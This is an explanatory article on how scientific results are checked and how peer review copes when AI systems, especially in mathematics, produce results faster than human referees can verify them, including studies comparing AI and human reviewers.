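# Scientific verification and expert consensus when AI outpaces human researchers

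## How scientific claims have been checked

Scientific verification is any procedure that gives people grounds, beyond the producer's own word, for accepting or rejecting a result. Examples include a physicist reading a colleague's manuscript for mistakes, a chemist repeating a synthesis from the published recipe, and a programmer running software that checks a mathematical proof step by step. Specialists gradually come to agree on a result as checks find no errors and other researchers succeed in building on it. No central body directs all this work or certifies the result as true. This agreement, called expert consensus, is most people's reason for believing most scientific findings. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were producing results in some fields, especially mathematics, faster than specialists could check them, and it became an open question how well the older ways of checking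 would continue to work.

### From announcement to textbook

In many fields a claim first becomes public as a preprint, a manuscript that its authors post online before any journal has reviewed it. Anyone can read it the same day, but at first readers have only the authors' argument and whatever data came with it.

Researchers usually send their manuscript to a journal, whose editors ask other specialists, called referees, to assess it before deciding whether to accept it. The survey *Emerging trends in peer review* describes a classical form of peer review in which the editors pick a small number of experts, who stay anonymous and do not confer with each other or with the authors. The referees suggest improvements and judge the manuscript by its novelty, its importance for the field and its interest to a broad readership. These criteria do not include correctness. Referees do look for errors,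 but they ordinarily work from the manuscript and do not repeat the experiment, so a paper can pass with a mistake that could not be detected from the text.

Peer review is also more recent than its standing suggests. The historian Melinda Baldwin, interviewed in The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018), traces the modern referee system to the nineteenth century, mainly at journals of learned societies, and found that *Nature* had no systematic outside refereeing until 1973. *Biomedical publishing* reports that *Science* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* made peer review routine only after the 1950s, and that *The Lancet* did so only in the 1970s. When the editor of *The Physical Review* sent a paper by Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen to an outside expert in 1936, Einstein, who was used to German editors choosing papers themselves, took offence and withdrew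 it.

Scientists took up peer review for two reasons. Editors were receiving more specialised work than they could judge alone, and American scientists had to defend their public funding against members of Congress who wanted a say in how it was spent. The scientists argued that only fellow experts could tell good research from bad, and they were so successful that peer review came to seem part of science itself. Baldwin (2026), in *In Referees We Trust?*, adds that many institutions had deliberately done without referees, and that their contemporaries did not think them less reliable as a result. Science must therefore have relied heavily on other checks for a long time, and since scientists adopted peer review to handle volume and politics, they could presumably change it again.

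The slower checks mostly begin after publication. Some researchers ask for the data and redo the analysis (reanalysis), and others run the whole study again (replication). Many more test the result indirectly by using it. A biochemist who designs an experiment around published findings about an enzyme will notice if the enzyme does not behave as described, though she may blame her own technique first and never write up the failure. Once several studies of a question exist, reviewers can pool them, and the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) treats such reviews as often more useful than focusing on whether single studies replicate. Textbook writers tend to take up a result last, after specialists have stopped arguing about it.

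Few claims go through all these steps. Many get no further than publication because nobody has the money or motive to repeat the work. The steps also differ between fields. Mathematicians usually have no data to reanalyse, and have mainly checked each other's new theorems by reading the proofs and then trying to use them.

### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

Researchers long used the words for repeating a study loosely, and sometimes in opposite senses. The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit, ran "Reproducibility Projects" that collected new data, which most researchers would call replication. Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) sets out definitions meant to end the confusion:

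- Reproducibility is whether the same analysis of the same data gives the reported result.
- Robustness is whether other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result.
- Replicability is whether a new study with new data gives a similar result.

Suppose a team gives a new sleeping drug to 60 adults with insomnia and a placebo to another 60, then measures how much longer each person sleeps after four weeks. Eleven people on the drug and three on the placebo drop out. Among those who finish, the drug group has gained an average of 30 minutes a night and the placebo group 10, so the team reports a benefit of 20 minutes. The gains vary widely between people, with a standard deviation of 45 minutes. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true benefits that fit the data, runs from about 3 to 37 minutes. Because the interval excludes zero, the result is statistically significant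 by the usual convention.

If a paper reports that a drug has an effect of 20 minutes, and a second team runs the paper's code on its data and also gets 20 minutes, the finding is reproducible. If the second team got 14 minutes because a line of code counted some patients twice, the paper would fail this test, the easiest it faces. Passing shows that the reported number comes from the data, but gives little reason to think the drug works, since a faulty analysis produces the same wrong number every time.

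A third team uses the same data but questions the decision to leave out the dropouts, since people may have quit because the drug did nothing for them. If the team counts all 14 as having gained nothing, the average gain falls to 49 × 30 ÷ 60 = 24.5 minutes in the drug group and 57 × 10 ÷ 60 = 9.5 minutes in the placebo group. The benefit is now 15 minutes, and the confidence interval barely includes zero. Both analyses are defensible. The estimated effect is still positive, but it is smaller and no longer statistically significant, so the finding is only partly robust.

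Then a hospital in another city recruits 400 new patients and repeats the trial. It finds a benefit of 6 minutes, with an interval from about 3 minutes less sleep to 15 minutes more. The replication has failed by the most common criterion, which requires a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Yet the two intervals overlap, and a drug with a real benefit of 8 or 10 minutes could easily have produced both results. The National Academies recognize that whether a result has been replicated may be a matter of degree, and that a failure to replicate need not mean anyone made a mistake. Perhaps the second hospital's patients were older, and the drug works less well in older people. That would be a discovery, but it would take further studies to establish.

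Reproduction and replication also give different results in real studies. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers re-examined published social and behavioural science. Teams at least approximately reproduced 74% of the 143 papers they tested but replicated only 49% of 164. Replication can also take much longer. With the file and the code, the second team in the example might finish in an afternoon, whereas the hospital needs four weeks to treat each patient and probably months of recruiting before that.

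### Correct, checked, understood, accepted

People often say that science has "confirmed" something and mean any of four different things.

A result is *correct* if the claim is true or, for a proof, if each step follows and the steps lead to the stated theorem, whether or not anyone has examined it. It is *checked* once it has passed a verification procedure carried out by someone other than its producer. Specialists have *understood* it when they can explain why it holds and apply the idea elsewhere. It is *accepted* when qualified specialists generally treat it as settled and build on it.

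A result can be correct without being checked, checked without being understood, and understood without being accepted. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had made it with the company's model Claude, as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language). The proof was correct that day, but outsiders had not finished checking it. A day later it had been checked but not yet understood. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof and treats explaining its new ideas as future work. The sleeping drug could be understood but not accepted. Pharmacologists might work out exactly which receptor it acts on and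 why sleep lengthens, and doctors might still decline to rely on it because the manufacturer paid for every trial.

Checking and understanding can also come in either order. A referee who follows a short proof line by line does both at the same time, which may be why mathematicians seldom needed to distinguish them. Software can check a proof before anyone understands it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes the first reactions to the proof and notes that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes expected mathematicians to accept it, if the code passed, before anyone understood it. Doctors have long prescribed drugs that work in good trials before anyone can say how they work.

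Outside mathematics, even a thorough check leaves room for error. The Center for Open Science therefore distinguishes "credible" from "true". A credible finding is worth taking seriously given its methods and evidence, but it may still be false.

### Why a check by a few serves everyone

Scientists rarely test each other's results. Public Health Post's *Trust and Verify* explains that repeating an experiment or a clinical trial takes a laboratory, money and time, so researchers rely on work they have not tested unless they find it implausible. Collaborators also trust work they may be unable to judge, as when an epidemiologist relies on a statistician's analysis.

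In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) grants that scientists typically trust their collaborators but argues that they need not. He says they could act on a colleague's report because the colleague is competent and trying, without assuming that the report is well founded. To show what can go wrong, he quotes a senior scientist who had been presenting a postdoctoral fellow's apparently groundbreaking data to others. The fellow had made up the data, and the laboratory accepted the result without anyone checking it because the senior scientist had stopped reviewing the original data after the first exciting results.

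This kind of trust is still sensible as long as somebody checks, because one careful check can serve any number of people once its outcome is public. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independently written checkers on it. A number theorist elsewhere gains little by doing so again, just as a physician who reads about a replicated trial gains little by repeating it.

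Checking works only if the checkers are independent enough of the producer to report bad news and readers can tell a checked result from an unchecked one. The second condition is hard to meet because a journal article looks much the same whether ten laboratories have repeated the experiment or none has. The supply of checkers is also limited. Schmaling and Kaplan (2025), in *Confronting the Crises in Peer Review and Academic Publishing*, point out that referees usually work without pay, while the volume of papers that need them has grown exponentially. If checkers fall behind, readers may go on trusting papers as before, because the papers will look the same.

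### More results than checks

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) recounts that AI models offered proofs of decades-old conjectures almost every week through the summer of 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the most famous problems in mathematics. By late November, Williams (2026) had reported a stronger solution in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, announced on the same day as the Riemann proof.

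If a field receives *A* new results a month and its specialists can check only *C*, the backlog of unchecked results grows by *A* − *C* every month, however good the results are. AI raises *A*. It also raises *C* wherever a computer can do the checking, which is how 17 million lines of proof could pass in a day. Other checks still depend on how fast people read. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems at once, and it withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Torres mentions a 940-page proof attempt, written without AI, that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading for months before it became public. Readers using AI models then reported problems in it within about eight hours, so AI can evidently speed up some of the reading. It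 does much less to speed up checks that depend on real-world events. The second trial of the sleeping drug would need its four weeks of treatment even if an AI system had designed the drug in an afternoon.

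## The limits of human peer review

If AI systems produce results faster than specialists can check them, science as a whole may still move only at the specialists' pace. This is the bottleneck argument, and it has three premises:

- New results arrive faster than people can check them.
- Checking a result takes people.
- Nobody can safely build on an unchecked result.

Together, these premises imply that usable knowledge grows only as fast as humans can check it. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which premise is false, and there are reasonable objections to each.

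The number of papers can grow faster than the number of results that need checking. If most of the new papers repeat known findings or answer questions that interest nobody, science loses little by leaving them unread, although somebody has to read a fair amount to identify them. Before AI, a field that doubled its output had usually gained many new researchers, who could referee as well as write. The strain on peer review therefore depends partly on whether the extra papers come from more researchers or from the same researchers working with AI.

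Checking research may not always require people. Proof assistants already check some mathematics without a human reader, and AI systems that write referee reports may come to do part of the work in other fields. But if software only helped referees work faster, even twice as fast, people would still limit the pace of review.

The risk of building on unchecked results depends partly on how many of them a piece of work needs. Suppose a new theorem relies on ten unchecked results, each 95% likely to be correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Researchers can limit the damage by keeping track of what they have assumed. For decades number theorists proved theorems that assumed the unproven Riemann hypothesis, and they stated the assumption each time, so everybody knew which proofs would fail if it turned out to be false. In a laboratory, building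 on a result can also test it. A chemist who tries an unverified catalyst may learn within days whether it works, whereas a doctor who adopts an unverified dose may harm patients before learning anything. Building on unchecked results is therefore more dangerous in medicine than in fields where errors show up quickly and do little harm.

Even if all the premises are true, human capacity limits only how many results people can check, and some results are worth thousands of others. Specialists who choose well what to check could make usable knowledge grow faster than the number of checked papers. That growth would depend largely on how they choose and how well they check.

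### How a backlog grows

Suppose a field's journals receive 1,000 manuscripts a month and its referees can review exactly 1,000. Submissions then start to grow by 5% a month and reviewing capacity by 1%. In the first month 1,050 manuscripts arrive and referees review 1,010, so 40 are left waiting. In month *k* the backlog grows by 1,000 × (1.05^*k* − 1.01^*k*), and adding up the months gives these totals:

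| Month | Submissions that month | Reviews that month | Papers waiting | Work waiting, at that month's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,796 | 1,127 | about 3,900 | 3.5 months |
| 24 | 3,225 | 1,270 | about 19,500 | 15 months |
| 36 | 5,792 | 1,431 | about 57,100 | 40 months |

The backlog is hardly noticeable at first. A single increase in capacity would relieve it only temporarily, though after a year an editor might still hope to clear it with one good recruitment drive. If the journals had doubled their pool of referees at the outset, submissions would have overtaken capacity again after about 18 months. To keep up permanently, the journals would have to expand capacity as fast as submissions grow.

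Long before the wait reaches 40 months, editors turn to triage, taking a quick look at every manuscript and giving a full review only to those that seem promising. By month 24 in the example, the referees can review only 39% of the manuscripts that arrive that month, even if they ignore the queue. They can read every paper at 39% of the old depth, or read 39% of the papers properly and reject the rest after a glance. A quick look has to rely on signs that are quick to check, such as clear prose, a familiar topic or a known name. AI has probably made clear prose a much less informative sign, since a language model can write clearly about a wrong result.

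### What referees are asked to read

Computer scientists publish mainly through annual conferences, which referee full papers much as journals do in other fields. Each conference has one deadline a year, so growth in submissions is easy to see. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, up from about 15,000 a year earlier. Doubling in a year means growing by about 6% a month, so the 5% monthly growth in the example is not extreme.

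AAAI's committee grew to over 28,000 members, nearly three times the previous year's, so its headcount grew faster than submissions. But Biswas and colleagues point out that conferences in this position have to recruit from an ever wider pool of people who may have less experience. Much of the reviewing falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors, as Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*. AAAI also used triage. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review got at least two human reviews and one clearly labelled AI review, but only those that passed this phase got more human reviews and a chance for their authors to reply.

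Theoretical computer science is a much smaller field, in which referees are supposed to follow difficult proofs. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, had about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. In a document explaining its 2027 rules, STOC expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without new policies. It adopted the policies, but its public list still shows 1,665 papers. The committee has 99 members. If three members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read in the 13 weeks between the deadline and the decisions, compared with about 24 at the old volume. In practice, members pass many papers to outside specialists, but those specialists also get requests from other conferences. According to the same document, submissions rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and ICLR, a large machine-learning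 conference, went from 12,000 submissions to 20,000 and then 60,000 in two years.

Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimate in *A billion-dollar donation* that reviewers worldwide spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020, before language models could write a passable paper. Outside computer science, the strain shows mostly in editors' difficulty finding reviewers. Haubrock (2026) and a large group of co-authors, writing mainly from ecology, describe researchers who get so many requests that they decline or never answer, and others who accept but leave much of the report to AI. They are describing their own working lives and give no refusal rate, but their account suggests that the number of qualified scientists in a field is a poor guide to how many reviews it can get.

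### How reliable referees were before AI

Referees did not reliably sort good papers from bad even before reviewing came under its present strain. Two experiments at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, tested how much a paper's outcome depended on who reviewed it.

In 2014 the organisers gave a random tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked independently. *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* gives the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

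| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepts** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejects** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. If each had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have disagreed on 37.5% (NeurIPS, 2021), so reviewing beat chance, though not by a wide margin. The first committee rejected 22 of the 44 papers that the second accepted (top row of the table), which alarmed many authors. The committees agreed more about weak papers, and each rejected about 82% of the papers that the other rejected.

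The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, again about a tenth of submissions, after the conference had grown roughly fivefold. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found disagreement on 23% of papers. Once again, about half of the accepted list would have changed if the conference had rerun its reviewing. This is bad news about peer review, but it's also evidence against the simple fear that more submissions make decisions more arbitrary, since fivefold growth had not noticeably done so. But that growth came before AI could write papers, and new authors presumably supplied many of the new referees. The researchers also concluded that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary, and a conference has to become more selective if submissions triple while the number of places stays the same.

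Disagreement does not prove either committee made a mistake. Besides soundness, NeurIPS referees judge novelty and importance, and competent people differ about those. A companion study republished by Communications of the ACM found that co-authors disagree about the relative quality of their joint papers, and suggests there may be no objectively right answer.

Researchers can measure how well reviewers detect errors by inserting some into papers on purpose. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) describes such a test with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Each reviewer was asked to assess three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors inserted. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper. Some then received training, and the averages for the next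 two papers were only slightly higher, at 2.7 and 3.0.

At a detection rate of 29%, two referees working independently would together catch about half of the major errors, and three would catch about 64%. Real panels probably do worse, since referees tend to notice the same conspicuous mistakes. Ordinary peer review therefore left many serious errors for later readers to find, even when referees had time. This complicates the bottleneck argument, because science loses less than one might think when a paper goes without a referee. But it also means that the refereed results scientists have been building on were never very safe, and that they relied on slower checks after publication to catch what the referees missed.

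### The 722 manuscripts

In the autumn of 2026, a single company produced a number of papers comparable to what conferences receive from thousands of people. OpenAI had begun training a new internal model on 28 August, and by 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems besides Navier–Stokes. The pace surprised the company's own mathematicians. OpenAI asked an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton for guidance on how to release the results.

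On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts, nearly as many as STOC used to receive in a year, into a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts offered solutions or progress on 372 of them, fewer than one in ten. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the version of its chatbot that spends longest on a question.

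If two referees each spent 20 hours on every manuscript, a modest amount for research mathematics, the reviews would take about 29,000 hours in total, or more than 14 years of full-time work for one person. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean code, which reduces the time needed to check correctness. Referees would still have to do the rest of their work, such as judging whether a result is new and whether anyone can follow the exposition.

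The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the next day all failed because of one sign error. According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction that the other two depended on. This shows the danger of building on unchecked results, even within a single release. The correction was very quick by journal standards. Three papers out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that is not the collection's error rate, since it counts only mistakes found within a day.

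OpenAI set up procedures for revising and citing the papers and promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes to help people understand the major results. The mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). In effect, the manuscripts had all joined the backlog at once, with no editor to decide which ones referees should read first.

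### Rationing and adding capacity

A conference or preprint server that receives too many papers can consider fewer of them or find more ways to check them. Most of the new rules of 2025 and 2026 limit how many papers are considered, though some do a little of both.

Volunteer moderators at arXiv, the preprint server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post much of their work, check only that a submission is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards. They do not referee it. Even this limited check has become hard to sustain. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

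In autumn 2025 arXiv stopped taking computer-science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review elsewhere. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, but moderators had let them through at their discretion. The change shifted work from arXiv's moderators to journals and conferences, so it added no capacity to science as a whole. Since 1 October 2026 arXiv has also limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active at a time. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

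The limit has not yet reduced total submissions. In October, the first month it applied, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). There might have been even more without the limit. But most researchers never write two papers a month, and co-authors can presumably take turns submitting, so it mainly restrains a few very prolific people. It would also restrain an AI company, since a single submitter with 722 manuscripts would need 30 years to post them.

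Avasthi (2026), a critic of gatekeeping in science publishing, objects to the principle of the limit because it makes the amount of science that enters the record each month depend on how much time volunteers have rather than on how much science people are doing. Researchers who use AI to get from one question to the next in days would have to hold results back, and rejected submissions also count toward the limit. Avasthi accepts that the pressure on moderators is real. The objection has some force because a preprint server's main job is to make work available, and nobody can check a paper they cannot see. But readers also suffer if the server posts so much that they cannot find what is worth reading.

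ICLR, the machine-learning conference that tripled in a year, limits each author to 20 papers. A team in which no one has published at a major venue may submit only one. If authors exceed their quota, ICLR rejects the excess papers at random, without anyone reading them. The 20-paper limit rations reviewing. The limit for newcomers is stricter because ICLR requires authors with a publication record to help referee, so a team of newcomers adds papers without adding an eligible referee. The refereeing duty is one of the few measures that increase human capacity as submissions grow. However, capacity grows with the number of authors rather than papers, and someone who uses AI to write five papers instead of one has no more time to referee.

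STOC's committee went furthest in rethinking the exchange between authors and referees. Its members were less worried about fraud than about people who generate a paper on an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or the proof. Such authors could give talks at the conference and be unable to answer basic questions. After what STOC describes as intense debates, the committee adopted these rules as experiments for 2027:

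- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, where the usual practice had been anonymous submission.
- The conference makes all submitted papers public.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains it.
- Authors and referees may both use language models, and must disclose how.

The five-paper limit rations submissions but doesn't add reviewing capacity, and 1,665 papers still arrived. Naming the authors saves some time by helping the committee find referees without conflicts of interest, and it should discourage people from submitting work they would be embarrassed to defend. Making papers public adds capacity because referees can put a public manuscript into a language model without breaching confidentiality, and anyone outside the committee who spots an error can report it. Allowing referees to use language models adds capacity directly,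 to the extent that the models find real errors, though the committee expects them to support referees' judgement rather than replace it.

In the video, which lasts 20 to 30 minutes, an author has to explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties, on camera and without an AI-generated presenter. A specialist may grasp the proof sooner from the video than from the text, which would add reviewing capacity. But 1,665 videos of 25 minutes come to nearly 700 hours, and STOC's instructions to authors do not require referees to watch any of them. The instructions do allow referees to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. Rejecting papers this way takes the committee little work, because the authors do most of it. It favors authors who understand their results, which may be what a conference wants from its speakers. However, a correct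 and important proof could be rejected because its author explained it badly, or because an AI system found it and no human yet understands it.

Reviewers also read the written papers selectively. STOC's call for papers requires authors to present their main ideas within the first twelve pages, and the committee reads the rest at its discretion. Proofs must be complete enough for a reader to verify, but the committee does not promise to verify them. This custom is old, but it matters more as submissions increase, because a proof in an appendix may then have no reader except its author. If AI wrote the proof, even the author may not have read it.

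Haubrock and co-authors would like other fields to treat referees' attention as a scarce resource and use it where it contributes most to scientific quality, leaving routine tasks to AI. This deliberate triage would add capacity only if AI did the routine tasks well. Theoretical computer scientists are considering a more basic change. After a meeting on 9 November 2026 about the future of FOCS, STOC's sister conference, the meeting's organisers circulated a questionnaire. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio's *FOCS community survey* asks which of the conference's traditional goals should remain a priority, including selecting and archiving the field's best refereed work. The survey is open until 4 January 2027.

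## AI reviewers compared with human referees

An AI reviewer is a system built on a language model that reads a manuscript and writes a referee report on it. If such systems review manuscripts as well as good referees, the second premise of the bottleneck argument, that checking requires people, is much weaker.

Researchers have measured the quality of AI reviewers by comparing their scores with those of human referees, by testing them on planted errors, as the *BMJ* tested its own reviewers, or by asking authors and editors how useful their reports are. A reviewer can do well by one measure and badly by another. For example, an author may be grateful for a courteous, detailed report that misses an error that invalidates the paper. A system that finds every sign error may still be no help in judging whether the paper is important.

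### Agreement with human referees

Agreement with human referees is the easiest of these to measure because some machine-learning conferences publish their reviews. *Style over Substance?* (2026) used 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. For each paper, the researchers compared one human referee's score with the average of the other referees' scores, then did the same for three AI models. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, agreement was 0.835 for the human referees, 0.882 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.811 for GPT-5.5 and 0.791 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

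One model agreed with the referees more closely than they agreed with each other, but a program that doesn't read the papers can do that too. Suppose the other referees give three papers average scores of 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, and the referee being compared with them is always 2 points too high or too low. A program that gives every paper a 5 is wrong by 2, 0 and 2 points, or 1.3 on average, compared with 2 for the human. Some older models came close to doing this. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two of them on ICLR papers and got average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group, from clear rejections to clear acceptances. Human referees gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8.

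Telling good papers from bad is harder. Given one accepted and one rejected paper at random, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the accepted one higher about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested three models on 300 ICLR papers. All three could separate accepted papers from rejected ones, but none could separate papers chosen for talks from those accepted only as posters, though the human scores did.

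Human decisions are a doubtful standard for judging AI reviewers. About half of NeurIPS's accepted list would have changed with a different committee, so a system that matched one committee perfectly would also have reproduced its arbitrary decisions. Referees differ even more in what they write. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, found that a second human referee raised only 25.8% of the criticisms in another referee's report, while an AI reviewer raised 27.1%. By this measure the AI reviewer is as good as a person, but only because two human referees' criticisms overlap so little.

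Disagreement between AI and human reviewers can still be informative when it follows a pattern. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, compared 12 models with the human reviews of 898 papers and found that the models tended to overrate weak submissions, although GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower than the referees did. Nearly all the models criticized unclear writing less than the human reviewers did. More worryingly, *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers may give lower scores to papers whose main contribution is to expose a failure or a risk, even when experts rate those papers as highly as others. If a field relied on these scores, such findings would be harder to publish.

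In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should judge AI reviewers by the errors they find, and no longer by how closely they resemble human reviewers. This seems right for correctness, but it leaves out novelty and importance. Those judgments can't be checked against known answers, so the opinions of authors and editors are probably the best evidence available.

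### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest collection of such opinions comes from AAAI's trial of AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues had found that simply asking a language model for a review gives poor results, so they divided the work into stages:

1. Software converts the paper to text, and the model receives this version along with the original PDF.
2. The model examines the paper five times, for its story (the problem and how the paper frames it), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It can run code to test the evaluations and the mathematics, and search the web for earlier work when it considers significance.
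3. The model compiles its findings into a draft, looks for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, and revises the draft.
4. An automatic check flags possible problems, such as a review that reveals the authors' identity, and a person inspects the serious ones.

The system produced all 22,977 reviews in less than a day, at under $1 each, using computing credits that OpenAI donated. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

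Authors and committee members then submitted 5,834 survey responses, rating human and AI reviews on nine criteria from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six, with the largest leads in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to presentation (0.54). They did worse on the other three, as respondents thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

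These ratings probably make the AI reviews look somewhat better than they were. People chose whether to respond and knew which reviews were written by AI. Human reviews also came with scores that could lead to a paper's rejection, while AI reviews had no scores. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, but they supplied about 65% of the responses about human reviews and only 29% of those about AI reviews. The overall comparison therefore partly reflects who answered.

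Committee members were less impressed. Almost half (49.4%) agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would likely have caught, though nearly as many (46.6%) agreed that it had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. In written comments about the pilot, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly.

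Readers also found the reviews too long, which is a common problem. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that GPT-5's reviews of ICLR papers averaged 3,447 words, against 454 for human reviews. At an ordinary reading speed, every referee, author and editor would need about 14 minutes to read an AI review instead of two. Generating the review may cost a dollar, considerably less than the time spent reading it.

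### Head-to-head comparisons

Kim and colleagues avoided some of the survey's problems by asking specialists about one criticism at a time. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The papers came from the physical, biological and health sciences. A scientist from the paper's subfield decided whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The scientists also picked the best and worst human referee for each paper.

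| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human referee | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human referee | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best referee, but their correct criticisms were more likely to matter. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best referee is statistically significant. These results seem to contradict the complaint at AAAI that AI reviews dwell on trivia. The explanation may be that Kim and colleagues limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms, while human reports contained almost nine on average. They regard the limit as a handicap for the AI, but it could easily have helped, since a reviewer allowed only five criticisms will leave out the typos. If so, journals could prevent much of the nitpicking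 by asking AI reviewers for fewer criticisms.

About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human referee had raised, and 82% of those were correct. But three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human referees' criticisms. An editor who replaced three human referees with three AI reviewers would lose about half of the human criticisms, and the AI reviewers would repeat each other far more than humans do.

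*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the boldest claim for AI reviewers. Its human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to comment on drafts before journal submission. The study covers 124 papers and 134 reviews, written between 2019 and 2026. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality, and former editors of major journals said the reviews were among the best they had seen. Earlier studies mostly compared AI with ordinary reviews from overworked referees, so this is a much harder test.

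Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the manuscript and the instructions given to the human reviewers, and once with a prompt written for the task and access to web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which was which. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They contained no fabricated sources and about a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviews.

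An AI judge might prefer the way AI systems write. King and Worthington tested for this by having the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and they also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. Still, a machine did most of the judging, and models from different companies can share preferences. The low rate of incorrect claims is also hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues, whose AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human referees. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any model Kim and colleagues tested, which may fully explain the difference. But checking claims against the manuscript mostly catches misreadings, and Kim and colleagues' specialists found that many wrong AI criticisms came from ignorance of how a subfield normally works, which manuscripts seldom explain.

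King and Worthington's study is strong evidence that AI can give authors better advice than they usually get, but much weaker evidence about who should decide what to publish. Their human reviewers were writing to help authors improve a draft, and were told not to focus on whether it met a particular journal's standard. King and Worthington also did not measure whether authors' revisions made the papers better, or what would happen to science if journals switched to AI reviewing.

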